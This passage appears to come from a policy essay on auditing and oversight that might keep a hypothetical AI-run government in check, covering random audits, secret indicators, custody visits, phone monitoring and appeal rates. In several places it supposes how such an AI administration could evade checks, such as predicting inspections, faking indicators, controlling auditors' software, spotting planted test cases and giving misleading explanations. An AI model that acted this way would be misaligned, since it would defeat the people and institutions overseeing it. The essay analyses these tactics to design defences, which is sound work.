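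So far, shortages of staff and money have done more visible damage to US official statistics than interference has. More than a third of senior posts at the Bureau of Labor Statistics were vacant at the start of 2026. The bureau had collected fewer consumer prices and dropped about 350 producer price indexes to save money. It could not run its household survey during the 43-day government shutdown in 2025, so the United States has no unemployment rate for October of that year, the first such gap in the bureau's history. A government that wanted less scrutiny could cut statistical budgets and blame the missing data on a lack of money.

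Foreign funding can protect statisticians from their own government, but it makes them depend on another country's government. In early 2025 the US government ended its support for the Demographic and Health Surveys, which had measured births, child deaths and nutrition in about 90 countries since the 1980s. Many of those countries lack a complete register of births and deaths, so the surveys were among the few ways to check what their ministries claimed. The Gates Foundation later gave money to finish some of the interrupted surveys.

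Several funders who commit money years ahead would be safer than one. A country could also copy Gujarat's surprise visits by having a foreign university re-interview a random sample of households from each official survey. This would cost far less than a second survey, and officials who altered answers would not know which ones the university would check.

### Random audits of roads and city halls

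In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that had each won a government grant to surface a dirt road. Auditors normally examined about 4 per cent of such projects. Before building began, randomly chosen villages learned that auditors would definitely come.

To measure theft, engineers dug samples out of the finished roads and estimated how much rock, sand and gravel the builders had used. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. On average, about 24 per cent of the reported spending was missing. Making an audit certain reduced the missing share by eight percentage points.

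Almost a fifth of the project's money still went missing in villages that expected an audit. The auditors mostly found procedural faults, which rarely prove theft. Officials in those villages also gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives. Nepotism seems to have replaced some of the theft, because hiring a relative leaves no money missing from the accounts.

Olken also encouraged villagers to do the checking themselves. Invitations raised attendance at public meetings about the accounts by about 40 per cent but had little effect on the total amount missing. They reduced theft from wages, which villagers had a personal reason to watch, but not from the budget for materials. Anonymous comment forms reduced theft only when schools handed them out. Forms handed out by the village government tended to reach its supporters.

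Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalysed the experiment and found that villagers' participation substantially reduced the missing money where no audit was due, but that this effect disappeared where an audit was due. They argue that people put less effort into watching officials when professionals are already doing it. An inspectorate could therefore weaken the informal scrutiny that exposed Robodebt.

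In 2003, Brazil's federal comptroller's office began choosing municipalities to audit by a public draw held alongside the national lottery, so anyone could see that the choice was random. It sent 10 to 15 auditors to each municipality for a week or two to examine accounts and inspect building work. A second random selection determined which projects they examined, so neither the mayor nor the auditors could influence the choice.

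By early 2015 the auditors had visited 1,949 municipalities, some of them more than once. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, compared municipalities facing their first audit with others that had been audited before. Corruption was about 8 per cent lower in those audited before. Where local media could spread the news, an audit of a neighbouring municipality reduced corruption by a similar amount. The audits did not reduce mismanagement.

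Most of the reduction seems to have come from fear of legal action. An audit made later legal action 20 per cent more likely, and in the economists' model the threat of legal consequences accounts for 72 per cent of the fall in corruption. In Puerto Rico, audit reports published just before elections reduced corruption only briefly. Avis and colleagues point out that Brazilian mayors, by contrast, could not anticipate their audits.

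An 8 per cent reduction is modest, and it depended on prosecutors and courts that an AI-run order might ignore. But random audits also reveal the extent of corruption, which few mayors would report themselves. In a sample of the Brazilian reports, officials had diverted about 30 per cent of the money that auditors examined.

### How many visits are enough?

Suppose a country has 10,000 police stations, welfare offices and other sites where the state deals with people, and that 1 per cent of them are seriously abusing someone. If inspectors visit 300 sites at random and always recognise abuse, the chance that they find at least one case is

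$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95.$$

If they recognise it only half the time, each visit has a 0.5 per cent chance of finding abuse, and the overall chance falls to

$$1 - 0.995^{300} \approx 0.78.$$

About 600 visits would bring it back to 95 per cent. The number needed hardly depends on how many sites the country has, so a large country does not need many more inspectors than a small one.

The second formula assumes that inspectors' mistakes at different sites are unrelated. That is reasonable when local officials each hide things in their own way, but one AI system might run every site and use the same trick at all of them. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the trick works everywhere and a 50 per cent chance that it works nowhere, the chance of finding any abuse in 300 visits is half of 95 per cent, or about 48 per cent. Sending more inspectors could not raise it above 50 per cent. Varying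 the methods would help more, for example by having some inspectors read files and others interview people in their homes.

A clean result also doesn't rule out abuse. If perfect inspectors visit 300 of 10,000 sites at random and find nothing, they can be fairly confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the sites are abusive, but that could still be almost 100 sites. If all the abuse happens at one site, the inspectors have only a 3 per cent chance of visiting it. They should therefore visit the most dangerous places, such as prisons, more often than random selection would. Even then, they will miss any site that is not on their list.

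### Hiding what counts

A withheld indicator is a measurement whose content or timing the evaluators keep from the system they are judging. In a school exam, for example, pupils know the syllabus but not the questions, so their safest plan is to study all of it. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham recommended the same approach for civil service exams in 1830.

Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, analyse when it works to keep workers uncertain about how they will be rewarded. In their model, an employer wants a worker to put effort into two tasks, but only the worker knows which one is easier. If the worker knows how much each task counts, they will concentrate on the easier one. The employer can instead announce two pay formulas, each favouring a different task, and choose between them at random once the work is done.

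Suppose a welfare agency has 10 units of effort to divide between speed and accuracy. Each unit produces 1.1 points of speed or 1 point of accuracy. The government can weight both scores equally, or toss a coin at the end of the year and count only one.

| Agency's plan | Score with equal weights | Score if the coin picks speed | Score if the coin picks accuracy | Average with the coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
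| All effort on speed | 5.5 | 11 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Equal effort on both | 5.25 | 5.5 | 5 | 5.25 |

With equal weights, the agency does best by ignoring accuracy. With the coin toss, ignoring accuracy still gives a slightly better average but carries a 50 per cent risk of scoring zero, so a cautious agency will divide its effort fairly evenly.

The method fails if the agency cares only about its average score, because 5.5 still beats 5.25. Ederer and colleagues prove that a transparent scheme is better when the worker isn't risk-averse enough. It is also better when the employer already knows which task the worker finds easier, or doesn't much mind if one task gets neglected. Even when secrecy works, the employer has to pay the worker more for bearing the risk. The need for risk aversion is a serious limitation for an AI-run order, since an AI system trained to maximise its expected score might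 not be risk-averse at all.

Secrecy can also deter an administration that isn't cautious, because it would have to fake more indicators to be sure of looking good. Suppose the administration values looking good on whichever indicator counts at 10, and the effort of faking any one indicator at 1. If it knows which one counts, faking it brings a net gain of 9. If evaluators will draw one of 20 at random, faking a single indicator brings an expected gain of 10/20 − 1 = −0.5, and faking all 20 brings a net loss of 10. But if AI cuts the effort per indicator to 0.1, faking all 20 takes effort worth only 2 and brings a net gain of 8. Withheld indicators therefore work best when they measure things that are hard to fake, such as the temperature in people's homes, and worst when they come from databases that the administration controls.

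*Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) adds that secrecy fades over time. Each time evaluators reward or punish someone, others can work out what was measured. Officials who are judged by the results may also leak the measures. Manheim therefore thinks secret measures work best when evaluators use them once before replacing them. For example, evaluators might keep a pool of 60 indicators and use a different five each year. Over time, though, an AI system that saw every result could probably learn what kinds of indicators they tend to choose.

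### Can a secret standard be fair?

People can't easily obey or challenge a standard they haven't seen. Evaluators could also abuse the secrecy by waiting for the results and then choosing indicators that condemn a government they dislike or clear one they fear. Manheim accepts that choosing measures afterwards can be unfair and create new opportunities for corruption. He suggests using an open procedure and having someone with no stake in the result make the decision. An earlier version, *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2020), proposes fixing the method of random selection in advance so that nobody can adjust it later.

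Evaluators could also give sealed copies of the chosen indicators to several courts and opposition parties at the start of the year. At the end of the year, the evaluators would open the copies and publish the indicators, the data and the calculations. Anyone could then check the verdict and confirm that the evaluators had not switched indicators midway.

This answers most of the objection but has drawbacks. Evaluators can't safely reuse an indicator soon after publishing it, and an agency that hears about a fault only at the end of the year can't correct it sooner. Evaluators who discover that someone is in danger would have to report it immediately.

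A better compromise is to keep the agency's duties public and only the details of the test secret. For example, everyone should know that an agency may not stop someone's benefits without a hearing, but the agency doesn't need to know which offices inspectors will visit next month or which 200 files they will read.

### When the system can predict the checks

Some air pollution monitors in the United States operate only once every six days, on a public schedule. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to compare air quality on the days when these monitors were on and off. The air was significantly worse on unmonitored days, especially when a city was at risk of breaking federal limits. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the temporary improvement.

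The EPA Office of Inspector General (2025), which oversees the US Environmental Protection Agency, also found that intermittent monitoring had led to underreported pollution. Where monitors ran every third day, fine soot was about 9 per cent higher on the days they were off, according to Oil & Gas Watch. In its report, the office accused no particular site of cheating.

Checks can work less well when they are very frequent. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, randomly varied how inspectors in Chile audited vendors who sold fish illegally, and sent mystery shoppers to see what the vendors did. Predictable visits worked less well than unpredictable ones. Very frequent visits also worked less well, because they gave vendors more chances to learn how to avoid fines.

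An AI administration could learn much faster than a fish vendor. It might predict an inspection from a train booking, a hotel reservation or a change in an inspector's calendar. Suppose it can predict nine visits out of ten and hide the abuse before inspectors arrive. With 1 per cent of sites abusive, the chance that 300 visits find anything falls from 95 per cent to

$$1 - (1 - 0.01 \times 0.1)^{300} \approx 0.26.$$

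Inspectors could make their visits harder to predict by rolling dice to choose the site on the morning of the visit, when they are already on the road. They could also travel to many places without inspecting anything there, so that their movements reveal less about where they will inspect.

### When the system supplies the data or the software

An administration that supplies its own data can improve the figures by not taking readings when it expects bad ones. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, developed a test for whether American local governments turn off pollution monitors when they expect bad air. They used the governments' public pollution alerts to identify the days when officials expected high pollution, then checked whether readings were more likely to be missing on those days.

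A few missing days can change an average a lot. Suppose a monitor is meant to run for 60 days, and the reading would be 30 on 55 of them and 90 on the other five. The true average is 35, but leaving out the five bad days lowers it to 30. Evaluators can remove the incentive to omit bad days by treating each missing day as a very bad one unless an outsider confirms that the equipment failed. The same rule could apply to lost case files. It would not catch false readings, so evaluators would still need some instruments of their own, preferably ones that send data directly to them, as China's automated pollution monitors did.

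Auditors who rely on the administration's software could lose all these protections at once. If the same AI system plans their visits, translates their interviews and summarises the files, it has their schedule in advance and controls what they learn on site. There is little evidence on this, because people did the checking in Gujarat, Indonesia and Brazil. Buying software from another company would help, but two AI systems with similar training might overlook or excuse the same abuses.

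Auditors can test their software by planting cases whose answers they already know. They might add 100 wrongful benefit decisions to a batch of ordinary files and count how many the software flags. If it flags only 60, they know not to trust it when it finds no wrongful decisions at an agency. Flagging all 100 would be more encouraging, but software biased towards the administration might recognise the planted files and flag only those. Auditors would still have to read some of the ordinary files themselves, on paper, and talk to the people named in them.

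## How could harm that no indicator tracks come to light?

Auditors who talk to the people named in a file may hear about a harm that nobody thought to measure. Journalists, prison visitors, judges and call-centre staff can hear about it too, and people can draw attention to bad conditions by leaving the country. Nobody has to pick the right indicator in advance, because the people who suffer or witness the harm decide what to report.

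### Famine and the press

A famine in British-ruled Bengal killed between two and three million people in 1943. Amartya Sen later calculated that the province's food supply was only about 5 per cent below the average of the previous five years, and higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. Wartime spending had driven up the price of rice, and many farm labourers could no longer afford it, but officials who looked at the total food supply saw little cause for alarm. Some historians think the harvest figures were wrong and the shortage was real, in which case the officials were relying on a false total.

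The famine became much harder to ignore after *The Statesman*, a British-owned newspaper in Calcutta, published photographs of starving people in August and attacked the government's response in October. Sen argued that a free press and elections would have forced officials to act far sooner, and that no functioning democracy had ever had a major famine. ThePrint quotes him as saying that Indian democracy, for all its failings, had "been adequate to eliminate major famines". China had neither a free press nor competitive elections when famine struck in 1958. *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness* (Besley and Burgess, 2002) cites estimates of 16.5 to 29.5 million deaths over the next three years. Local officials had exaggerated their harvests, and at the worst point the government believed it had 100 million tonnes more grain than it did. A free press might have corrected the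 government's information as well as embarrassing it.

Critics reply that people have starved under elected governments, for example in the Indian state of Bihar in 1966, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. Whether these cases refute Sen's claim depends on how many deaths make a famine and how well a democracy has to function, and a defender who tightened the definitions after every case would make it impossible to test. Critics also think democracy is not the only thing that prevents famines. Under India's Famine Codes, which date from the 1880s, local officials were supposed to watch for poor harvests and rising food prices, and to respond with food and paid work. Major famines still followed in 1896, 1899 and 1943, so officials had sensible indicators for 60 years and often failed to act on them.

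Besley and Burgess compared 16 Indian states from 1958 to 1992. All of them held elections and had a fairly free press, but some had far more newspaper readers than others. When food production fell by 10 per cent, a state with median newspaper circulation distributed 1 per cent more public food, while a state at the 75th percentile distributed 2.28 per cent more. States with more readers also spent more on relief after floods.

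Newspapers in regional languages accounted for these differences, while Hindi and English papers had no measurable effect. A regional paper is more likely to report a failed harvest nearby, and the affected farmers are more likely to be able to read it. The result also makes it less likely that education explains both the higher newspaper circulation and the better governments, since education should have raised the circulation of English papers too.

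The reason newspapers worked in India may not apply to an AI-run order. In Besley and Burgess's model, some politicians always help people in need, some never do, and others help if it wins them votes. Publicity affects only the last group. Politicians in the model also try harder when vulnerable people make up more of the electorate. About half of Indians were below the poverty line in those years, whereas the people who lost their income support in the imagined country are 0.5 per cent of the population. An AI administration that ignores parliament wouldn't need their votes anyway.

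Newspapers are also better at reporting sudden disasters than permanent ones. Sen and the economist Jean Drèze estimated in the 1980s that India's ordinary death rate was so much higher than China's that it meant more extra deaths every eight years than China's famine had caused. Indian newspapers were free to report this, but they did not treat chronic hunger as news. They might not treat a gradual loss of human influence as news either. Reporters also depend on insiders to leak documents, and an agency run by AI systems would have few human employees to do so.

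### Visiting people in custody

Prisoners can't easily contact a newspaper, so someone has to visit them. The United Nations' *Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture* (2002) creates a subcommittee of independent experts who visit the countries that join, and requires each of those countries to set up a visiting body of its own. It had 96 members by November 2025, according to Scoop's *UN Torture Prevention Body Announces 2026 Visit Plan As Liquidity Challenges Persist*. Governments that join promise the inspectors:

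- the number of people in custody, and the number and location of the places that hold them;
- access to any place that people can't leave because an authority has ordered, or knowingly allowed, their detention;
- a free choice of which places to visit and whom to interview;
- interviews without witnesses;
- protection from punishment for anyone who talks to them, even if the information is false.

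A government can object to a particular visit only temporarily and for urgent reasons, such as serious disorder at the site. A declared state of emergency is not enough. The subcommittee tells a country that it is coming, but the protocol doesn't require it to warn a particular prison. A government may therefore know when the inspectors will arrive without knowing which cells they will ask to see.

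The inspectors' findings don't always reach the public, because the subcommittee normally publishes a report only if the government asks it to. By the end of 2025 it had delivered 95 reports, of which 58 were public, according to UN Geneva's *Vice-Chair of the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture Presents Annual Report* (2026). Confidentiality probably persuades some governments to cooperate, but it also lets them keep a warning secret. If a government refuses to cooperate or to improve conditions, a second UN committee can publish the report without the government's consent.

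The subcommittee is also short of money. It planned eight country visits in 2025 but could afford only four, during which it inspected more than 100 places and interviewed more than 900 people. At four visits a year, it would take 24 years to visit every member once. Europe's separate committee made 22 visits in 2025 and inspected 182 places, including 69 police stations, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Council of Europe's Committee for the prevention of torture (CPT)*.

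Governments can also refuse to let inspectors in. In October 2022 Australia denied the subcommittee access to some places of detention. According to the ACT Inspector of Correctional Services' *NPM Joint statement* (2024), the subcommittee suspended its visit and called it off the following February, which it had previously done only in Rwanda. A refusal like this is at least public, so people outside know that the subcommittee did not inspect those places.

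### Do the visits prevent torture?

Richard Carver and Lisa Handley studied torture in 16 countries across a period of about 30 years. They scored how common, widespread and severe it was, then compared the scores with each country's law and practice on detention, prosecution, complaints and monitoring. Carver reports in *Detention safeguards* that protections in the first hours and days after an arrest were the most effective, provided that police followed them. In Britain, for example, a 1984 law introduced free lawyers at every police station and electronic recording of interviews. Carver considers the law the decisive step in almost eliminating torture from the country's criminal justice system.

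Monitoring and prosecution also reduced torture, but by less. Complaints bodies had no detectable preventive effect, although Carver notes that they may still help the people who use them.

The study did not test the UN protocol itself. According to the Association for the Prevention of Torture, only two of the 16 countries had a working national visiting body under the protocol, and only for part of the period. Petersen points out in *Factor interaction in prevention of torture* that Carver and Handley did not analyse how the different protections affect one another. If visits work mainly by making police obey the rules on lawyers and recordings, the study would attribute much of the visits' effect to those rules.

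Police can evade both the rules and the inspectors by holding people without officially recording it. According to Carver, police in Kyrgyzstan delay registering people they have arrested and don't tell their families. An inspector who opened every official cell in the country would not find these detainees. Relatives would notice that someone was missing, so inspectors need to hear from families as well as prisoners.

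An AI-run police force might have little reason to torture anyone. Carver found that police in these countries mostly used torture to get evidence, and that they had less reason to once they could use phone data or electronic surveillance. An AI system with plenty of surveillance data could hold thousands of people in clean, well-heated cells because it predicted that they would commit crimes. Visitors who looked only for injuries and overcrowding might find nothing wrong. To notice the harm, they would also have to ask each prisoner the reason for their detention and when they last saw a judge.

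### Phoning people to ask

Most people a government wrongs are not in custody, and many have a phone. In 2018 the Indian state of Telangana handed out cheques worth about $0.9 billion to help 5.7 million farmers prepare for planting. In *Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery Using Phone-Based Monitoring*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) tested whether phoning farmers would make officials deliver the money more reliably.

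They randomly chose 122 of the 498 local officials in charge of distributing the cheques. The government told them that a call centre would phone at least 100 of their farmers, ask whether and when the cheque had arrived, and send the results to the officials and their supervisors. The officials knew which outcomes would count but not the exact formula, so the rating was partly a withheld indicator.

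The researchers judged the results from bank records, so officials couldn't improve them by telling farmers what to say on the phone. Where officials did not expect calls, 83 per cent of farmers eventually cashed their cheques. The threat of calls raised this by 1.3 percentage points, which reduced the number of farmers who got nothing by 7.8 per cent. It also raised the share who got the money before the monsoon by 2.4 points, from 69 per cent. Among the quarter of farmers with the least land, the share who cashed their cheques rose by 2.2 points. The calls cost 3.6 cents for each extra dollar that reached a farmer.

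The officials seem to have worked harder simply because they knew about the calls. By the time the performance reports came out, farmers had already cashed about 95 per cent of the cheques they would ever cash, so the information in the reports could hardly have helped.

The calls were cheap and useful, but more than nine in ten of the farmers who would have gone unpaid without them still went unpaid. The government had phone numbers for only 61 per cent of farmers, and the call centre completed interviews with fewer than half of those it tried to reach. Farmers without a listed number seem to have benefited about as much as the others, perhaps because officials had no easy way to serve one group and neglect the other. The state government also badly wanted the scheme to succeed because an election was approaching.

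The callers mostly asked about the cheques, so they were still measuring something the government had chosen in advance. A call centre looking for unexpected harm could add an open question, such as "Has any public office treated you unfairly this year?" The call centre should be independent of the government, because someone who has just lost their benefits may not want to criticise the agency to its own caller. Even then, an AI administration that controlled the phone network could listen in, or divert the calls to artificial voices that said everything was fine.

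### Why fewer complaints can mean more harm

Phoning people is a much better way to find harm than waiting for them to complain. India's subsidised food programme serves hundreds of millions of people, and by one estimate 32 per cent of the food never reaches them. Yet Muralidharan and colleagues report that the programme registered only 8,292 complaints between 2012 and 2016, and suggest that people may not expect complaining to help.

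A fall in complaints could mean that an agency has improved, or that people have become frightened or given up. The share of appeals that succeed is more informative, because fear can reduce the number of appeals without changing that share. Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year and independent judges always reverse the wrong ones that come before them. In the second year the agency makes twice as many wrong decisions, but everyone is 70 per cent less likely to appeal:

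| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Appeals against wrong decisions | 1,000 | 600 |
| Appeals against correct decisions | 900 | 240 |
| Total appeals | 1,900 | 840 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 53% | 71% |

The agency could announce that appeals had fallen by 56 per cent, but the reversal rate would show that something had gone wrong, because fear deters people equally whether or not they were wronged. But if only 200 of the wronged people had dared to appeal in the second year, the reversal rate would have fallen to 45 per cent, so random checks of unappealed decisions are still necessary.

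The reversal rate also means little if judges share the agency's mistake, as Dutch courts did over childcare benefits. A successful appeal should oblige the agency to look for everyone else in the same position. Otherwise it can lose individual cases and keep making the same mistake in others, as the Australian government did over Robodebt.

### When people leave

People can also show what they think of a government by moving away. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called complaining about an organisation "voice" and leaving it "exit". An emigrant doesn't have to explain the decision to anyone or fit it into a survey's categories. The country that receives emigrants can count them too, so their own government can't easily hide how many have left.

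Between 1949 and 1961, more than 2.5 million of East Germany's roughly 18 million people left for the West. West Germany registered them as they arrived, so the East German government could not plausibly deny the exodus. After East Germany built the Berlin Wall in August 1961, departures fell to a small fraction of their earlier level, although people had no less reason to leave. Low emigration is reassuring only if people are free to leave and another country will take them.

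Even free movement gives a mixed signal, because people also move for work. Most residents of the United Arab Emirates are foreigners, though the state is repressive. Prisoners can't leave, and the poorest people often can't afford to. Hirschman also noticed that exit can weaken voice, because the people who leave first may be the ones who would have protested most effectively.

A worldwide AI-run order would remove emigration as a signal, because nobody could move beyond its reach and no foreign government would be counting arrivals. Even without a world government, emigration could become less informative if every country used much the same AI systems to run its police and welfare agencies, since moving would change little. A state that no longer needed workers or taxpayers might also be happy to see its critics leave. A partial substitute would be to keep some offices where human officials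 make the decisions and track how many people choose them. Some people would choose them out of habit, but a sudden increase would be worth investigating.

### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act will give people some of these openings. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess how a high-risk AI system could affect fundamental rights before they use it. The assessment must cover who could be harmed and how, who will oversee the system, and how anyone affected can complain. Article 86 lets people ask for an explanation of certain decisions that seriously affect them, including the AI system's role. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations, notes that this right applies even if a human official took part in the decision.

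In July 2026 the EU postponed most duties for high-risk AI systems, which had been due to start that August. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to AI in areas such as policing, migration, the courts and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

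The rights assessments are among the postponed duties. The right to an explanation, which is in a different chapter, was not postponed. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so it isn't clear how much people can use it before then.

An explanation is more likely than an assessment to reveal an unexpected harm. The agency writes the assessment before it starts using the system, so the assessment can include only harms that somebody foresaw. An explanation goes to a person who knows the facts of their own case. If Robodebt's letters had explained income averaging, many recipients would have spotted the mistake. But an AI system could write a convincing explanation that had little to do with how it reached the decision. The Act also exempts systems that governments use only for defence or national security,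 and a government could try to put preventive detention in that category.

### Combining the checks

Each of these channels has gaps that another might cover. The design below draws together evidence about human governments, and nobody has tested it against an AI government.

| Check | Failure it addresses | How it could be defeated |
|---|---|---|
| Report the worst-off groups beside the average | Dilution | Choose groups that split up the victims |
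| Count everyone in custody | Omission of prisoners from surveys | Hold people in unofficial places, or call their detention something else |
| Visit places at random | Displacement of abuse to places nobody watches | Predict the visits, or keep places off the list |
| Keep independent records | Falsification | Cut the record-keepers' funding, or supply their software |
| Let people appeal to humans who can reverse decisions | Omission of harms nobody foresaw | Frighten people out of appealing, or obey only the minor rulings |
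| Treat missing data as a warning | Omission by cancelling a survey or series | Invent plausible data |

Whether a breakdown by group reveals harm depends on how the groups are chosen. If the 50,000 people who lost their income support are spread evenly across ten regions, they make up only 0.5 per cent of each, so figures for the worst-off region will hide their losses just as the national average does. Comparing people whose benefits had stopped against everyone else would reveal those losses. Outsiders should therefore be able to choose new groupings after the data are collected, with safeguards for privacy.

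A count of people in custody is most useful when it includes arrivals and departures. Suppose a prison system holds 5,000 people on 1 January, admits 3,000 during the year, releases 2,600 and records 40 deaths. It should then hold 5,360 at the end of the year. If inspectors visit every prison unannounced on that day and count 5,310 people, the authorities have to account for the other 50. Families and lawyers could also compare the names in the prison records with their own lists of missing people, which might reveal prisoners who were never officially counted.

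The rule about missing data would cause false alarms, for example over the unemployment rate missing from US data because of the 2025 government shutdown. A warning should lead to questions and an attempt to recover the data by other means. The rule also needs independent records, in case the administration invents the missing figures.

Only the appeals test whether people still have influence over the government, and an administration could pass that test for years by obeying rulings about individual benefits. Parliament could set a harder test by ordering an agency to work without its AI systems for a week each year. If the agency refused, or had too few trained staff to pay claimants on time, that would show it could no longer easily do without the AI systems. A successful week would be less conclusive, because a system that expected to be back in charge after a week would have little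 reason to resist.
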